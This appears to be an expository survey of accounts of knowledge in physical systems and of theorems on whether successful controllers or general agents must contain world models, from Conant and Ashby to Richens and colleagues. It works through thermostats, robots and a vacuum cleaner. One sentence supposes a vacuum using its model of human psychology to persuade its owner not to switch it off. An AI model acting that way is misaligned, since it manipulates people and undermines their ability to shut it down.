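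Cohen and Meskin proposed an account of information based on counterfactuals instead of probabilities, and defended it against two critics in *Counterfactuals, Probabilities, and Information* (2008). Roughly, the computer's memory carries the information that the object is by the door if the memory would have been different had the object been elsewhere. This avoids choosing a probability distribution, but it doesn't exclude the rock, because its electrons would also have been different if the cities below had been elsewhere.

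A more promising suggestion is to look for stability under small changes. One reader observed that if the rock had been a couple of atoms further to the left, it would have had different traces, whereas a ship a couple of atoms to the left would still have produced the same chart. Another reader noted that the traces on the computer's case disappear when measured slightly less precisely, while the contents of its memory do not. Stability seems to rule out the rock, but it isn't enough for knowledge, because the rings in a tree trunk are a stable record of past summers that the tree never uses.

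One commenter accepted Flint's conclusion about the rock. On this view, the rock contains knowledge of human affairs when considered as a quantum object, but not when considered as an ordinary large object. The position is consistent, but it doesn't help the owner of the vacuum cleaner. She would learn nothing from hearing that the vacuum has mutual information with her household, since her curtains have it too.

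Flint's other counterexample to mutual information as a measure of knowledge is weaker. A computer might use an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor, and so gain knowledge of itself. But the mutual information between anything and itself is its entropy, and an accurate diagram adds no entropy because the circuit already determines the diagram. The measure therefore stays the same while the computer learns. A reader suggested looking at only part of the computer. If that part is the memory, and the processor counts as its environment, the mutual information does rise, but this requires knowing where the memory is.

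### Digital abstraction layers

Flint then tried to exclude the rock by restricting where the information can be. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, he considers ways of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but an engineer who knows only whether each cell is "high" or "low" can predict what the computer will do next. DNA has a similar layer, in which each position holds one of four molecules and so stores 2 bits. Most groupings don't work like this. In the Game of Life, knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of active cells is not enough to predict whether that number will be odd or even at the next step.

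The resulting definition treats knowledge as mutual information between the groups in a region's digital layer and the detailed state of the whole system. Files and genomes qualify, while stray traces of light on a rock do not. Flint also hoped that this would solve the problem of self-knowledge, but a commenter pointed out, and Flint conceded, that the detailed state of a computer completely determines which group it is in, so the mutual information between the two is just the entropy of the groups.

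The objection applies beyond self-knowledge. Since the region is part of the whole system, the mutual information in the definition always equals the entropy of the region's digital layer, even if the layer's contents have nothing to do with the outside world. A computer that filled its memory with random digits would get the highest possible score. Comparing the layer only with what is outside the region would fix this, but the definition would then no longer cover self-knowledge.

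The repaired definition still faces what seems the best counterexample in the series, a computer that records everything its camera sees. Suppose one vacuum cleaner stores a year of video, and another turns the same video into a compact model of when people are at home and what annoys them, then deletes the video. Processing cannot add information about the household, so by this definition the second vacuum has less knowledge than the first, or at best the same amount, even though its model is what would worry the owner. Appealing to stability or to digital layers doesn't help, since a video file is both stable and digital.

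### Go-karts and a sinking ship

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint considers a definition of knowledge based on what an entity does rather than what a region contains. Under this definition, knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of its environment.

His first example is a computer that must send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. At the start, it has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is, because it still has time to search. Just before it transmits, it has settled on one position and will fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge has made its performance more sensitive to how the world is, although people usually think knowledge makes an agent more flexible.

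Flint proposes a test for accumulated knowledge that he calls kidnapping. A go-kart uses a camera to plan its way through a right turn. Just as it enters the turn, the experimenter swaps in a left turn. The kart has already begun to steer right, so it does worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start. The size of this loss, over many such swaps, indicates how much knowledge the kart had accumulated. A cruder kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself does no worse after the swap. This is still true if it carries a hard drive that records all its sensor data, so the test correctly doesn't count merely recording data as accumulating knowledge.

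The test also gives some odd results. For example, by this test a leather shoe accumulates knowledge of a foot, because after one person has worn it for a month, it fits another person worse than if he had worn it from the start. The test needs a measure of performance too, and the physics of the shoe doesn't determine whether comfort is the right one.

Flint rejects the definition for a different reason. In his example, a ship's crew draw an accurate chart of a coast as they sail along it, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the chart. No action depended on the chart, so on this definition no knowledge accumulated. But anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen knowledge accumulating. One commenter saw no difficulty, since the crew acquired knowledge and then lost it. Flint agrees that this is the natural description, but replies that the definition rules it out. He also has a practical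 concern, because a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology would worry him even if it never acted on that model.

The ship example refutes any definition that requires actual use. It is less effective against a definition based on what the crew could do. Kidnapping already involves imagining a change to the environment, so one can also imagine ordering the crew to find a harbour in fog. They would do better with the chart than without it, even if a storm was in fact certain to sink them. Block's distinction between a capacity and a disposition allows for this, much as it did for the robot with the flat battery.

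### Usable by whom?

If a definition counts imagined uses, the rock may again qualify as knowledge, because a being with unlimited time and perfect instruments might be able to learn about human affairs from its surface. A definition therefore has to limit who does the reading and how much work they put in. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post, argued that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to agents nearby. If he is right, predicting which objects people will count as knowledge requires a model of who might read them.

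Another reader proposed that a region contains knowledge about something, for a given agent, to the extent that the agent can adapt its behaviour to that thing by observing only the region. For example, a navigator can steer by a chart without seeing the coast. Ten thousand hours of video from passing ships would also contain the shape of the coast, but he would have to watch it and work out the shape before he could steer. The video therefore contains the knowledge in a less accessible form, and the same seems true of data recorders generally.

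John Wentworth suggested a related model for economic agents. A medieval smith wants to treat iron according to its composition, but he has to treat two kinds the same way if he can't tell them apart. With two treatments available, he has only two possible rules: use the first on everything or use the second on everything. A note identifying the iron lets him choose a treatment for each kind, which gives him four possible rules. In this model, knowledge is the removal of a constraint on his choices. This handles the unused chart well, because the chart gave the crew more options even though they drowned without using it. But Wentworth starts with an agent and its options, so he doesn't answer Flint's original question.

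In a comment on Flint's opening post, Chloe Thompson proposed measuring accessibility, without mentioning a reader, as K(x) − K(x | r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a fact x, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest such program when given the region's state r. She soon noticed that a program's length doesn't show how hard the information is to use, because a short program can take centuries to run, for instance by trying every possible key to an encrypted chart. On average, her measure is also close to ordinary mutual information.

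Flint was reluctant to make knowledge relative to a reader. He asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed for any intelligent species to decode. There is a difference, but it can be stated in terms of readers, because a great many possible readers could use the artefact with modest effort and hardly any could use the rock.

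### And for what?

One reader recommended keeping "knowledge is mutual information" as a basic notion and building richer ones on top of it. On this proposal, information is accessible when it improves an object's ability to achieve some goal. If an event slightly rearranges a sleeping man's cells and he never notices, his body has information about the event, but not information accessible for any goal that matters to him. The basic notion is worth keeping as a measure, and theorists can use it to calculate how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment. As an account of what Flint was looking for, though, the proposal depends mostly on what "goal" means, as he pointed out in reply. He had also come to think that knowledge has a lot to do with being useful for a goal.

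Even with the two vacuum cleaners, which one has more usable information depends on the goal. The year of video is more useful to an owner looking for her lost keys, while the model of her habits is more useful to a burglar who wants to know when the house will be empty.

Referring to a goal need not bring back the whole idea of an agent, because a goal can be a set of physical states, such as those in which the ship is in harbour. An experimenter could blank the chart and count the starting positions from which the ship still arrives. If there are fewer than before, the chart contained information that the ship and crew could use to reach harbour. She could also erase the vacuum's model of human psychology. If the floors stayed just as clean, she would have learned only that the model was no use for cleaning. She would need a separate test to find out whether it would have helped the vacuum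 persuade its owner not to switch it off.

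## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

An experimenter needs access to a vacuum cleaner's memory to erase its model and see whether the floors stay clean. She wouldn't need this test if success at a task proved that an agent had a model. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered roughly that kind of proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought it would let an engineer planning air traffic control start by building a model without worrying that it might be a waste of time. They also thought brain scientists could conclude from it that a brain which keeps its owner alive efficiently must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

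Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is much weaker than the claim people still cite it for, that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, found psychologists and neuroscientists citing it this way, as well as a roboticist who told new graduate students that learning the best policy entails learning a model.

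### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends on both. For a simple heating controller, S could be the weather, R the heating setting and Z how the bedroom feels:

| | Mild day | Cold day | Freezing day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heating off** | right | too cold | too cold |
| **Heating low** | right | right | too cold |
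| **Heating high** | too hot | too hot | right |

The controller observes the weather and picks a setting, possibly at random, so p(R | S), the probability of each response in each state, describes it completely. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. The exact formula for entropy, in bits, is

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and highest if all the outcomes are equally likely.

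Suppose the three kinds of day are equally common. A controller sets the heating to off on mild days and to high on freezing days. On cold days it tosses a coin to choose between low and high. The bedroom is then right with probability 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6 and too hot with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the controller always chose low on cold days, the bedroom would always be right and the entropy would be zero.

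The proof generalises this improvement. Suppose that a regulator is optimal, but that in some state it sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. Now change the regulator so that in this state it produces the likelier outcome slightly more often and the other slightly less often. If q is the combined probability of the two outcomes, the entropy can be written as

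H(Z) = H(Z with the two outcomes merged) + q × (entropy of the split between them).

The change affects only the split. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and a 100–0 split has none. Because the change makes the split more uneven, it lowers the entropy of Z, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce only one outcome in each state.

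The controller can still choose randomly between responses that lead to the same outcome. On mild days, for example, it could toss a coin between off and low, since the bedroom will be at the right temperature either way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". Always using the same one of the equivalent responses removes the randomness without changing any outcome. Doing this for every state makes the response a function of the state, R = f(S), which completes the proof.

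An outcome can have low entropy and still be bad. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood (2024) repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always keeps a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. Conant and Ashby also considered defining success as keeping the outcome within a set of good ones. They preferred entropy because it applies even to outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

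### Why a function is not a model

Conant and Ashby describe f as a model because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. But the mapping can discard almost all information about those states. A heating controller that chooses low on both mild and cold days and high on freezing days is also optimal, even though you can't tell a mild day from a cold one by its setting.

Thobani gives the example of a golfer putting on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at a constant angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of the hole's location, so the theorem holds, but nobody could learn anything about the hole from the putter's angle. Harwood also thinks it makes no sense to call a constant regulator a model, and would treat the theorem as a result about random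 variables.

At the other extreme, John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the example of a regulator that merely copies a complicated system's state as its response, to show how silly this notion of a model is. A short note, *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), observes that the supposed model is really a policy, a rule from states to actions. The delivery robot with the table therefore has as good a "model" as the robot with the floor plan, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either robot to handle a tenth room.

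The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only good regulators without needless randomness. Conant and Ashby think the others are more complex than necessary, but Thobani remarks that a device with no noise can take an engineer more work to build. The proof also requires the regulator to observe the state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings, although the paper's own definition draws partly on the idea that a model mirrors its target.

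### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first drops the assumption that the regulator sees the system's state. His regulator instead receives an observation X and chooses the response with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). If two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's states, a response that is best after one is also best after the other. The simplest optimal response therefore depends only on p(S | X), the probability of each state given the observation. Wentworth did not know whether this also held for a regulator that minimises entropy, but Harwood later proved a version for that case in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025).

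However, a regulator could look up the best response to each observation in a table without calculating any probabilities. To show that something inside the regulator must match those probabilities, Wentworth makes the information arrive in two stages. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary of it, M. It then receives Y, which determines the task, and must respond using only M and Y.

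For example, suppose the delivery robot passes the door between rooms 3 and 6 every morning and receives its errand in the afternoon. If the door has a padlock or a "closed" sign on it in the morning, it will be locked that afternoon with probability 0.9. If the door is ajar, the probability is 0.1. The robot needs to remember which probability applies, but not whether it saw a padlock or a sign.

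Now add a third possibility, that the robot sees a caretaker standing by the door with his keys. The door will then be locked with probability 0.8. Whether the robot needs to remember him separately from the padlock depends on its errands. Suppose that on one errand, trying the door saves 17 seconds if it is open and wastes 3 seconds if it is locked. At a probability of 0.8, trying the door saves 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 seconds on average and wastes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the robot should try it. At 0.9, it saves 1.7 seconds and wastes 2.7, so the robot should go round. A robot whose memory didn't distinguish the caretaker from the padlock would sometimes choose the wrong route.

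If there is such an errand for every pair of different probabilities, an optimal robot has to store different summaries whenever the probabilities differ. If its memory is also as small as possible, it stores the same summary whenever the probabilities are the same. M then corresponds exactly to p(S | X), however the robot encodes it.

Wentworth's result has four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions, and it must carry information from one stage to the next. Its memory must contain no more than optimal decisions require. The tasks must also be varied enough that every difference in probabilities matters to at least one of them. If the robot only carried parcels between rooms 1, 4 and 7, the best memory would contain nothing about the door. Later theorems about agents that can reach many different goals also rely on varied tasks.

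One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that very different systems can lead to the same M, so nobody could reconstruct how the system works from M alone. The robot's stored 0.9, for example, doesn't include which rooms the door connects or what happens when the robot pushes against it. That information is at best implicit in the rule that turns the robot's memory and errand into a route, and the rule could be a lookup table. The result therefore shows that the regulator stores a belief about the current state of its environment, which is only part of a world model.

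Another reader hoped the result would show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks must build internal models. He acknowledged that real training might not be varied enough, in which case a network would store whatever had affected its performance so far. Wentworth broadly agreed, but added that anyone applying the result would have to work out which parts of the network and its surroundings correspond to the variables. A third reader worried that a regulator with only rough estimates of the probabilities could go wrong by fitting its memory to them exactly.

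*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that the repair is just a corollary of an earlier result. That result says the smallest summary of some data X that keeps everything relevant to S is the set of probabilities p(S | X). Wentworth replied that he at least somewhat agreed. A short proof can still be useful. The requirement that memory be minimal seems a more serious limitation, because a robot with a large hard drive could keep the whole morning's video and work out the probabilities when it got its errand. It would make the same deliveries, but its memory would not have the structure that the theorem describes.

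### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result about systems that change over time. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states it informally, saying that a good controller has to incorporate a model of the process that generates the signals it is meant to track.

A simple example is a house that needs a steady 2 kilowatts of heat to stay at 21 degrees. If the controller supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree below 21, the house never gets there, because at 21 degrees the heating would be off. The temperature settles nearly two degrees too low. A better controller also keeps a running total of past shortfalls and adds heat in proportion to it. The total grows until the house reaches 21 degrees and then stays constant, supplying the 2 kilowatts without any further error. Engineers call the running total an internal model because, like the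 steady heat loss, it can hold a constant value by itself. To cancel a heat loss that rises and falls every day, the controller would need a part that oscillates with the same period.

Wonham's general version covers a controller, the thing it controls, and an outside process that disturbs it. According to Thobani, this version assumes that the states of the controller and of the thing it controls are functions of the state of the outside process, and that someone who saw the full sequence of the controller's states could work out how the outside process began. It also assumes that control eventually becomes perfect, and that the controller then runs by itself, each state determining the next. Wonham derives from these assumptions that different states of the outside process always correspond to different states of the controller. This rules out a constant controller, such as the golfer's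 putter, unless the outside process is constant too.

A reader of the tutorial *The Internal Model Principle* suspected that the theorem assumes its own conclusion. The author largely agreed, but explained that the principle's defenders also claim that real controllers meet the theorem's assumptions when they work. An engineer can check whether a particular controller meets those assumptions, but cannot infer it just from the controller working.

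### A spring and a rock

Thobani argues that too many things count as models even under this stricter principle. In his main example, a bicycle with a suspension spring rides over bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The outside process is the ground under the front wheel, and the controller is the spring. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, and the length stops changing once the ground is level. The spring satisfies all the assumptions and both criteria for an internal model. But it never predicts the ground ahead, and if someone lifted the wheel into the air, the spring's length would no longer carry any information about the ground.

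One could respond by requiring the controller to keep matching the outside process while cut off from it. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock up the beach if it is high and drags it down to the seabed if it is low. No later wave affects the rock, but it emits radiation in a regular pattern, which serves as a natural clock. The rock's position indicates which kind of wave came first, and the clock indicates how many have come since, so together they determine the height of the current wave. One can therefore group the rock's states so that they match the waves and satisfy the criteria.

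Thobani adds that nobody could use the rock to predict waves, because the list of clock states in each group would be infinitely long. This is less convincing for waves that simply alternate, since anyone who could read the clock as a count would only need to check whether the number was odd or even. His better reason is that the rock does nothing with the match between its states and the waves, so the match doesn't explain any success the rock has. Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The floor plan that a robot's steering program never uses would fail this test.

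His conclusion covers only what the theorems prove. Internal models may well be necessary for many tasks, and he would like a new principle that shows when they are.

### The thermostat

An ordinary thermostat seems to work without a model. It turns the heating on when the room falls below one temperature and off when the room rises above a slightly higher one. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, nevertheless grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", but denies that this makes it conscious.

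Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's post, objected that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats. In the theorem, the regulator responds to S, which here is the weather. A thermostat has no information about the weather and responds to Z, the room temperature, which its own actions affect. Kennaway thinks every real control system works this way. A heater twice as powerful would let the thermostat cope with colder weather, but would otherwise make no difference to how well it worked.

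Harwood suggested dividing time into steps, so that the temperature at one step affects the response at the next. Kennaway replied that time has no natural steps for a thermostat, and that even with steps, the response depends on the previous outcome instead of the system's state. Another commenter gave the example of a robot that estimates its position by counting the turns of its wheels and never measures where it is. Kennaway answered that such a robot controls only its estimate, which can drift from the robot's true position.

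In another exchange, a reader imagined a heating controller that measures only the outdoor temperature and uses a good model of the house to decide when to run. Kennaway pointed out that the model would have to include how well the walls conduct heat, how many people and pets were in the room, and much else, and would save only the cost of a thermometer. A controller that can measure and correct its errors doesn't need information about what caused them, so a cheap thermostat that measures the room's temperature can keep the room warm in weather its designers didn't anticipate.

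Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of control and thought it inferior, because the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs, so the entropy of the outcome cannot fall to zero. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of icy air, whose nervous system detects the cold at the skin and acts before the blood cools, so the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. A thermostat does allow some variation, but half a degree hardly matters in a bedroom. Kennaway notes that precision temperature controllers also measure only temperature. Such controllers typically respond to both the current error and the running total of past errors. By the engineers' definition, the running total is a model of a constant disturbance. This is compatible with Kennaway's claim that such a device has no model of the house, because the running total contains no information about walls or pets.

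### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Researchers in artificial life, who study simple simulated creatures and robots, have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, account for these cases by redefining what it means to have a model. On their view, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly. They place this view in the tradition of Dennett's intentional stance.

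Their agent has an internal state x, and its environment has a state y. At each step, x determines an action, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent moves to a new state. The observer chooses a good set, the combinations of x and y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty "regulating set", which the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The belief that the observer attributes to an agent in state x is then

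B(x) = { y : (x, y) is in the regulating set }.

This belief is a list of the states that the environment might be in, without probabilities.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that gets one degree warmer at each step while the heating is on and one degree colder while it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the good set contains all temperatures from 19 to 21, the thermostat and the room can cycle forever through (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20). An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

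These beliefs also change as they should. When the heating is on and the room is at 19 or 20, one step of heating brings it to 20 or 21. If the next reading is 21, the thermostat switches the heating off, and the attributed belief becomes "20 or 21", which includes the true temperature. This belief is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details as long as it never rules out a state that is still possible, and a device with only two states can't retain much detail.

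They prove in general that, for a given good set and candidate regulating set, an agent is a good regulator if and only if the attributed beliefs update consistently, imply at every step that the agent is succeeding, and are non-empty for at least one state of the agent. The theorem doesn't assume that the regulator is optimal, simple or able to see everything, but the proof covers only deterministic systems in discrete time.

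This generality allows for trivial models, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer always has to attribute the same belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. The golfer's fixed putter would also have a trivial model. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects would have a rich model that changes with the evidence. Most systems fall in between, and Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject the advice Conant and Ashby gave to engineers, since the theorem doesn't imply that a designer has to begin by building a model.

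This interpretation depends heavily on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use. Different choices can lead her to attribute different beliefs to the agent. She also needs to know how the environment responds to the agent. Because the theorem is an equivalence, attributing these beliefs to an agent predicts only its continued success in that environment.

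Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooling unit by mistake. At 19 degrees the thermostat switches the unit on, the room falls to 18, and the thermostat leaves the unit running as the room gets colder. Its readings are accurate throughout, but it cannot use them to detect that its switch now has the opposite effect. The observer could not have predicted this from the beliefs they had attributed to the thermostat, because they had inferred those beliefs from the old wiring.

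## What must an agent know if it can reach many different goals?

A thermostat needs almost no information about the house because it has only one goal. An observer also can't learn much about an environment from a single-goal agent. Suppose the delivery robot always heads for the charger in room 9 and chooses each move based on the room it is in. There are four possible moves in each of the other eight rooms, so it could be following any of 4⁸ = 65,536 rules. Finding out which one gives at most 16 bits of information about the building. Recording how often each of the twelve doors sticks, to the nearest per cent, would take about 80 bits.

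A robot that can reach many goals reveals more, because each goal requires its own choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, someone could work out an approximate world model from its policy alone. This is a selection theorem, John Wentworth's term for a proof that any agent which performs well enough must have a certain internal structure or carry certain information.

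The theorem is relevant to an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of it. If he was right, developers could build general agents without solving the hard problem of modelling the world.

### Goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and their effects have fixed probabilities. It can also get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. The robot's building meets these assumptions if the robot can tell the two grey rooms apart and the doors don't wear out.

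A simple goal consists of some acceptable states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and sequences into either-or choices. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and alert him. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so "reach room 6, then be in room 9 at the next step" has a depth of 2.

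The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

This must hold for every goal up to some depth n. If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 45% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of zero can still fail often if the goals are hard.

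### The error bound

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the estimate worked out from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 51, and a door opens half the time, the estimate of that probability is off by at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. For an event that happens one time in a hundred, the limit is about 0.021, about twice the probability being estimated. The agent may therefore have no information that distinguishes a rare event from an impossible one, which matters when the rare event is harmful, such as a fall down the stairwell.

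When P is exactly 0 or 1 the error bound is zero, so the estimate for a door that never opens is exact. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, on goals up to depth 451, has the same error bound as the agent above. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails at long tasks must have learned an accurate model, as long as it succeeds at some fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

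### A series of bets

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose an examiner wants to know how often the robot gets into room 6 when it moves south from room 3. The door has deteriorated and now opens 70% of the time, but she doesn't know this. She gives the robot a goal with two options:

- Begin by moving north, then try the door ten times, with at most k successes.
- Begin by moving south, then try the door ten times, with more than k successes.

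The first move serves only to commit the robot to one option. After each try it has to go back to room 3, which it can always do eventually, and there is no deadline. If it plays as well as possible, its chance of success therefore depends only on the door. The chances for the middle values of k are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
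| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

An optimal robot bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. The examiner divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. (The published algorithm subtracts a half from k first, which makes little difference when there are many tries.) She only has to ask for the robot's first move at each k, so it never needs to touch the door.

The estimate was exactly right by luck, since the robot would also have switched at 7 if the door opened between about 65% and 74% of the time. More tries would narrow this range. Each try adds two steps to the goal, reaching the door and getting the required result, so ten tries plus the first move give a depth of 21. The depth of 51 in the earlier calculation corresponds to 25 tries.

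A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would also switch at 7. Betting on "at most 6" would give it a 35% chance of success instead of 65%, which is a larger loss than a failure rate of 0.1 permits. A failure rate of 0.5 permits that loss and the wrong bet at k = 7, but not the wrong bet at 5 or 8, so such a robot might switch at 6, 7 or 8. The general proof uses the fact that a count of successes is unlikely to be far from its average, so an agent that switched far from the true value would be turning down a much better bet.

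To reconstruct the whole building, the examiner repeats this for every room, move and possible destination. That makes 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 probabilities, most of them zero. If she halves the range of k each time, she needs at most four questions per probability, or about 1,300 in all.

### Agents with only immediate goals

For goals of depth 1 the bound is useless, because n − 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, no method can narrow down any transition probability from its policy, even if the agent is optimal for every such goal.

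The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, like a robot on an icy slope that slides the same way whatever its wheels do. Every action is equally good for every immediate goal, so any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and no policy can rule out such an environment.

In an ordinary building, an examiner can use a short-sighted robot's choices to compare how likely different moves are to succeed. If the robot moves south from room 3 when told to be in room 6 at the next step, then south is at least as likely to get it there as any other move. But the robot would choose south whether the door opened nine times in ten or two times in ten. Goals with many tries let the examiner estimate this probability by varying the number of successes specified in the goal until the robot chooses differently.

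### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained each agent on between 500 and 10,000 random actions in that environment, with ten agents for each amount.

With goals up to depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. With goals up to depth 50, the errors were 0.157 and 0.034. Increasing the depth to 600 hardly reduced them further. The remaining error presumably comes from the agents themselves, since questioning an agent can't recover information it never acquired.

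However much experience the agents had, they failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions and its guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem would have predicted. This is encouraging for using the method on imperfect agents.

The experiment is weaker evidence against Brooks, because its agents planned with an explicit model that they had built from their experience. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that asking the right questions can recover a model that is known to be there. It did not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would also do well enough for the method to work.

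### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had already proved a related result about agents that keep the same objective while their environment changes. They showed how to recover which things cause which, and how likely they are.

Suppose a program decides each morning whether a shop should display umbrellas. It scores a point for displaying them on a rainy morning or leaving them in the stockroom on a dry one. It can't see the sky, but a camera shows whether the pavement is wet. It rains on 30% of mornings, and the pavement is normally wet only when it rains, so the program displays umbrellas whenever the pavement is wet.

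The council then starts hosing the pavement on a randomly chosen fraction q of mornings, and someone tells the program what q is. The probability of rain on a morning with a wet pavement is now

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which falls below one half when q exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. An optimal program stops displaying umbrellas at that point. An observer who had no idea how often it rained could calculate it from the switch, as q / (1 + q) = 0.3. The switch also reveals the direction of causation. If wet pavements caused rain, hosing them would bring rain too, and the program would never have a reason to ignore them.

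Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, optimal decisions under every mixture of such changes determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the agent's score. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model they determine has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to adapt well.

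Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on its environment. It therefore applies to the umbrella program, whose window display doesn't change the weather, but not to the delivery robot. The 2025 theorem covers the robot but recovers less causal information. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan for any goal in a fixed environment using the probabilities of what comes next. Those probabilities are usually the same whichever of two simultaneous things causes the other, so the agent has to know which is the cause only if someone might intervene on one of them.

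### Agents that choose at random

The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Many trained agents choose partly at random, and randomness can replace knowledge to some extent. A robot with no information about the door could toss a coin for every bet about it and win half of them, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Its failure rate on these goals would be at most 0.5.

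*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the coin-tosser is the limiting case for this proof. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random if their failure rate is below 0.5, but the guarantee is weaker. For a failure rate of 0.1, a depth of 51 and a door that opens half the time, the error is at most about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

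Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A bet on ten tries of the door covers 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, but Cifuentes needs only either-or goals with two sequences, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row. If the door opens 70% of the time, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.343, of a single failure 0.3, and of four successes in a row 0.24. An optimal robot therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. Those two preferences alone show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

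For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below 0.5, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The result extends the theorem to more agents, because an agent only has to be good at a fairly small set of simple goals, rather than at every goal of a certain depth. Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment.

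### A robot that cannot see

Cifuentes extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only partly, or not at all. If a robot fails to reach its goals rarely enough, it must carry information about how often each door sticks, even if its camera is broken.

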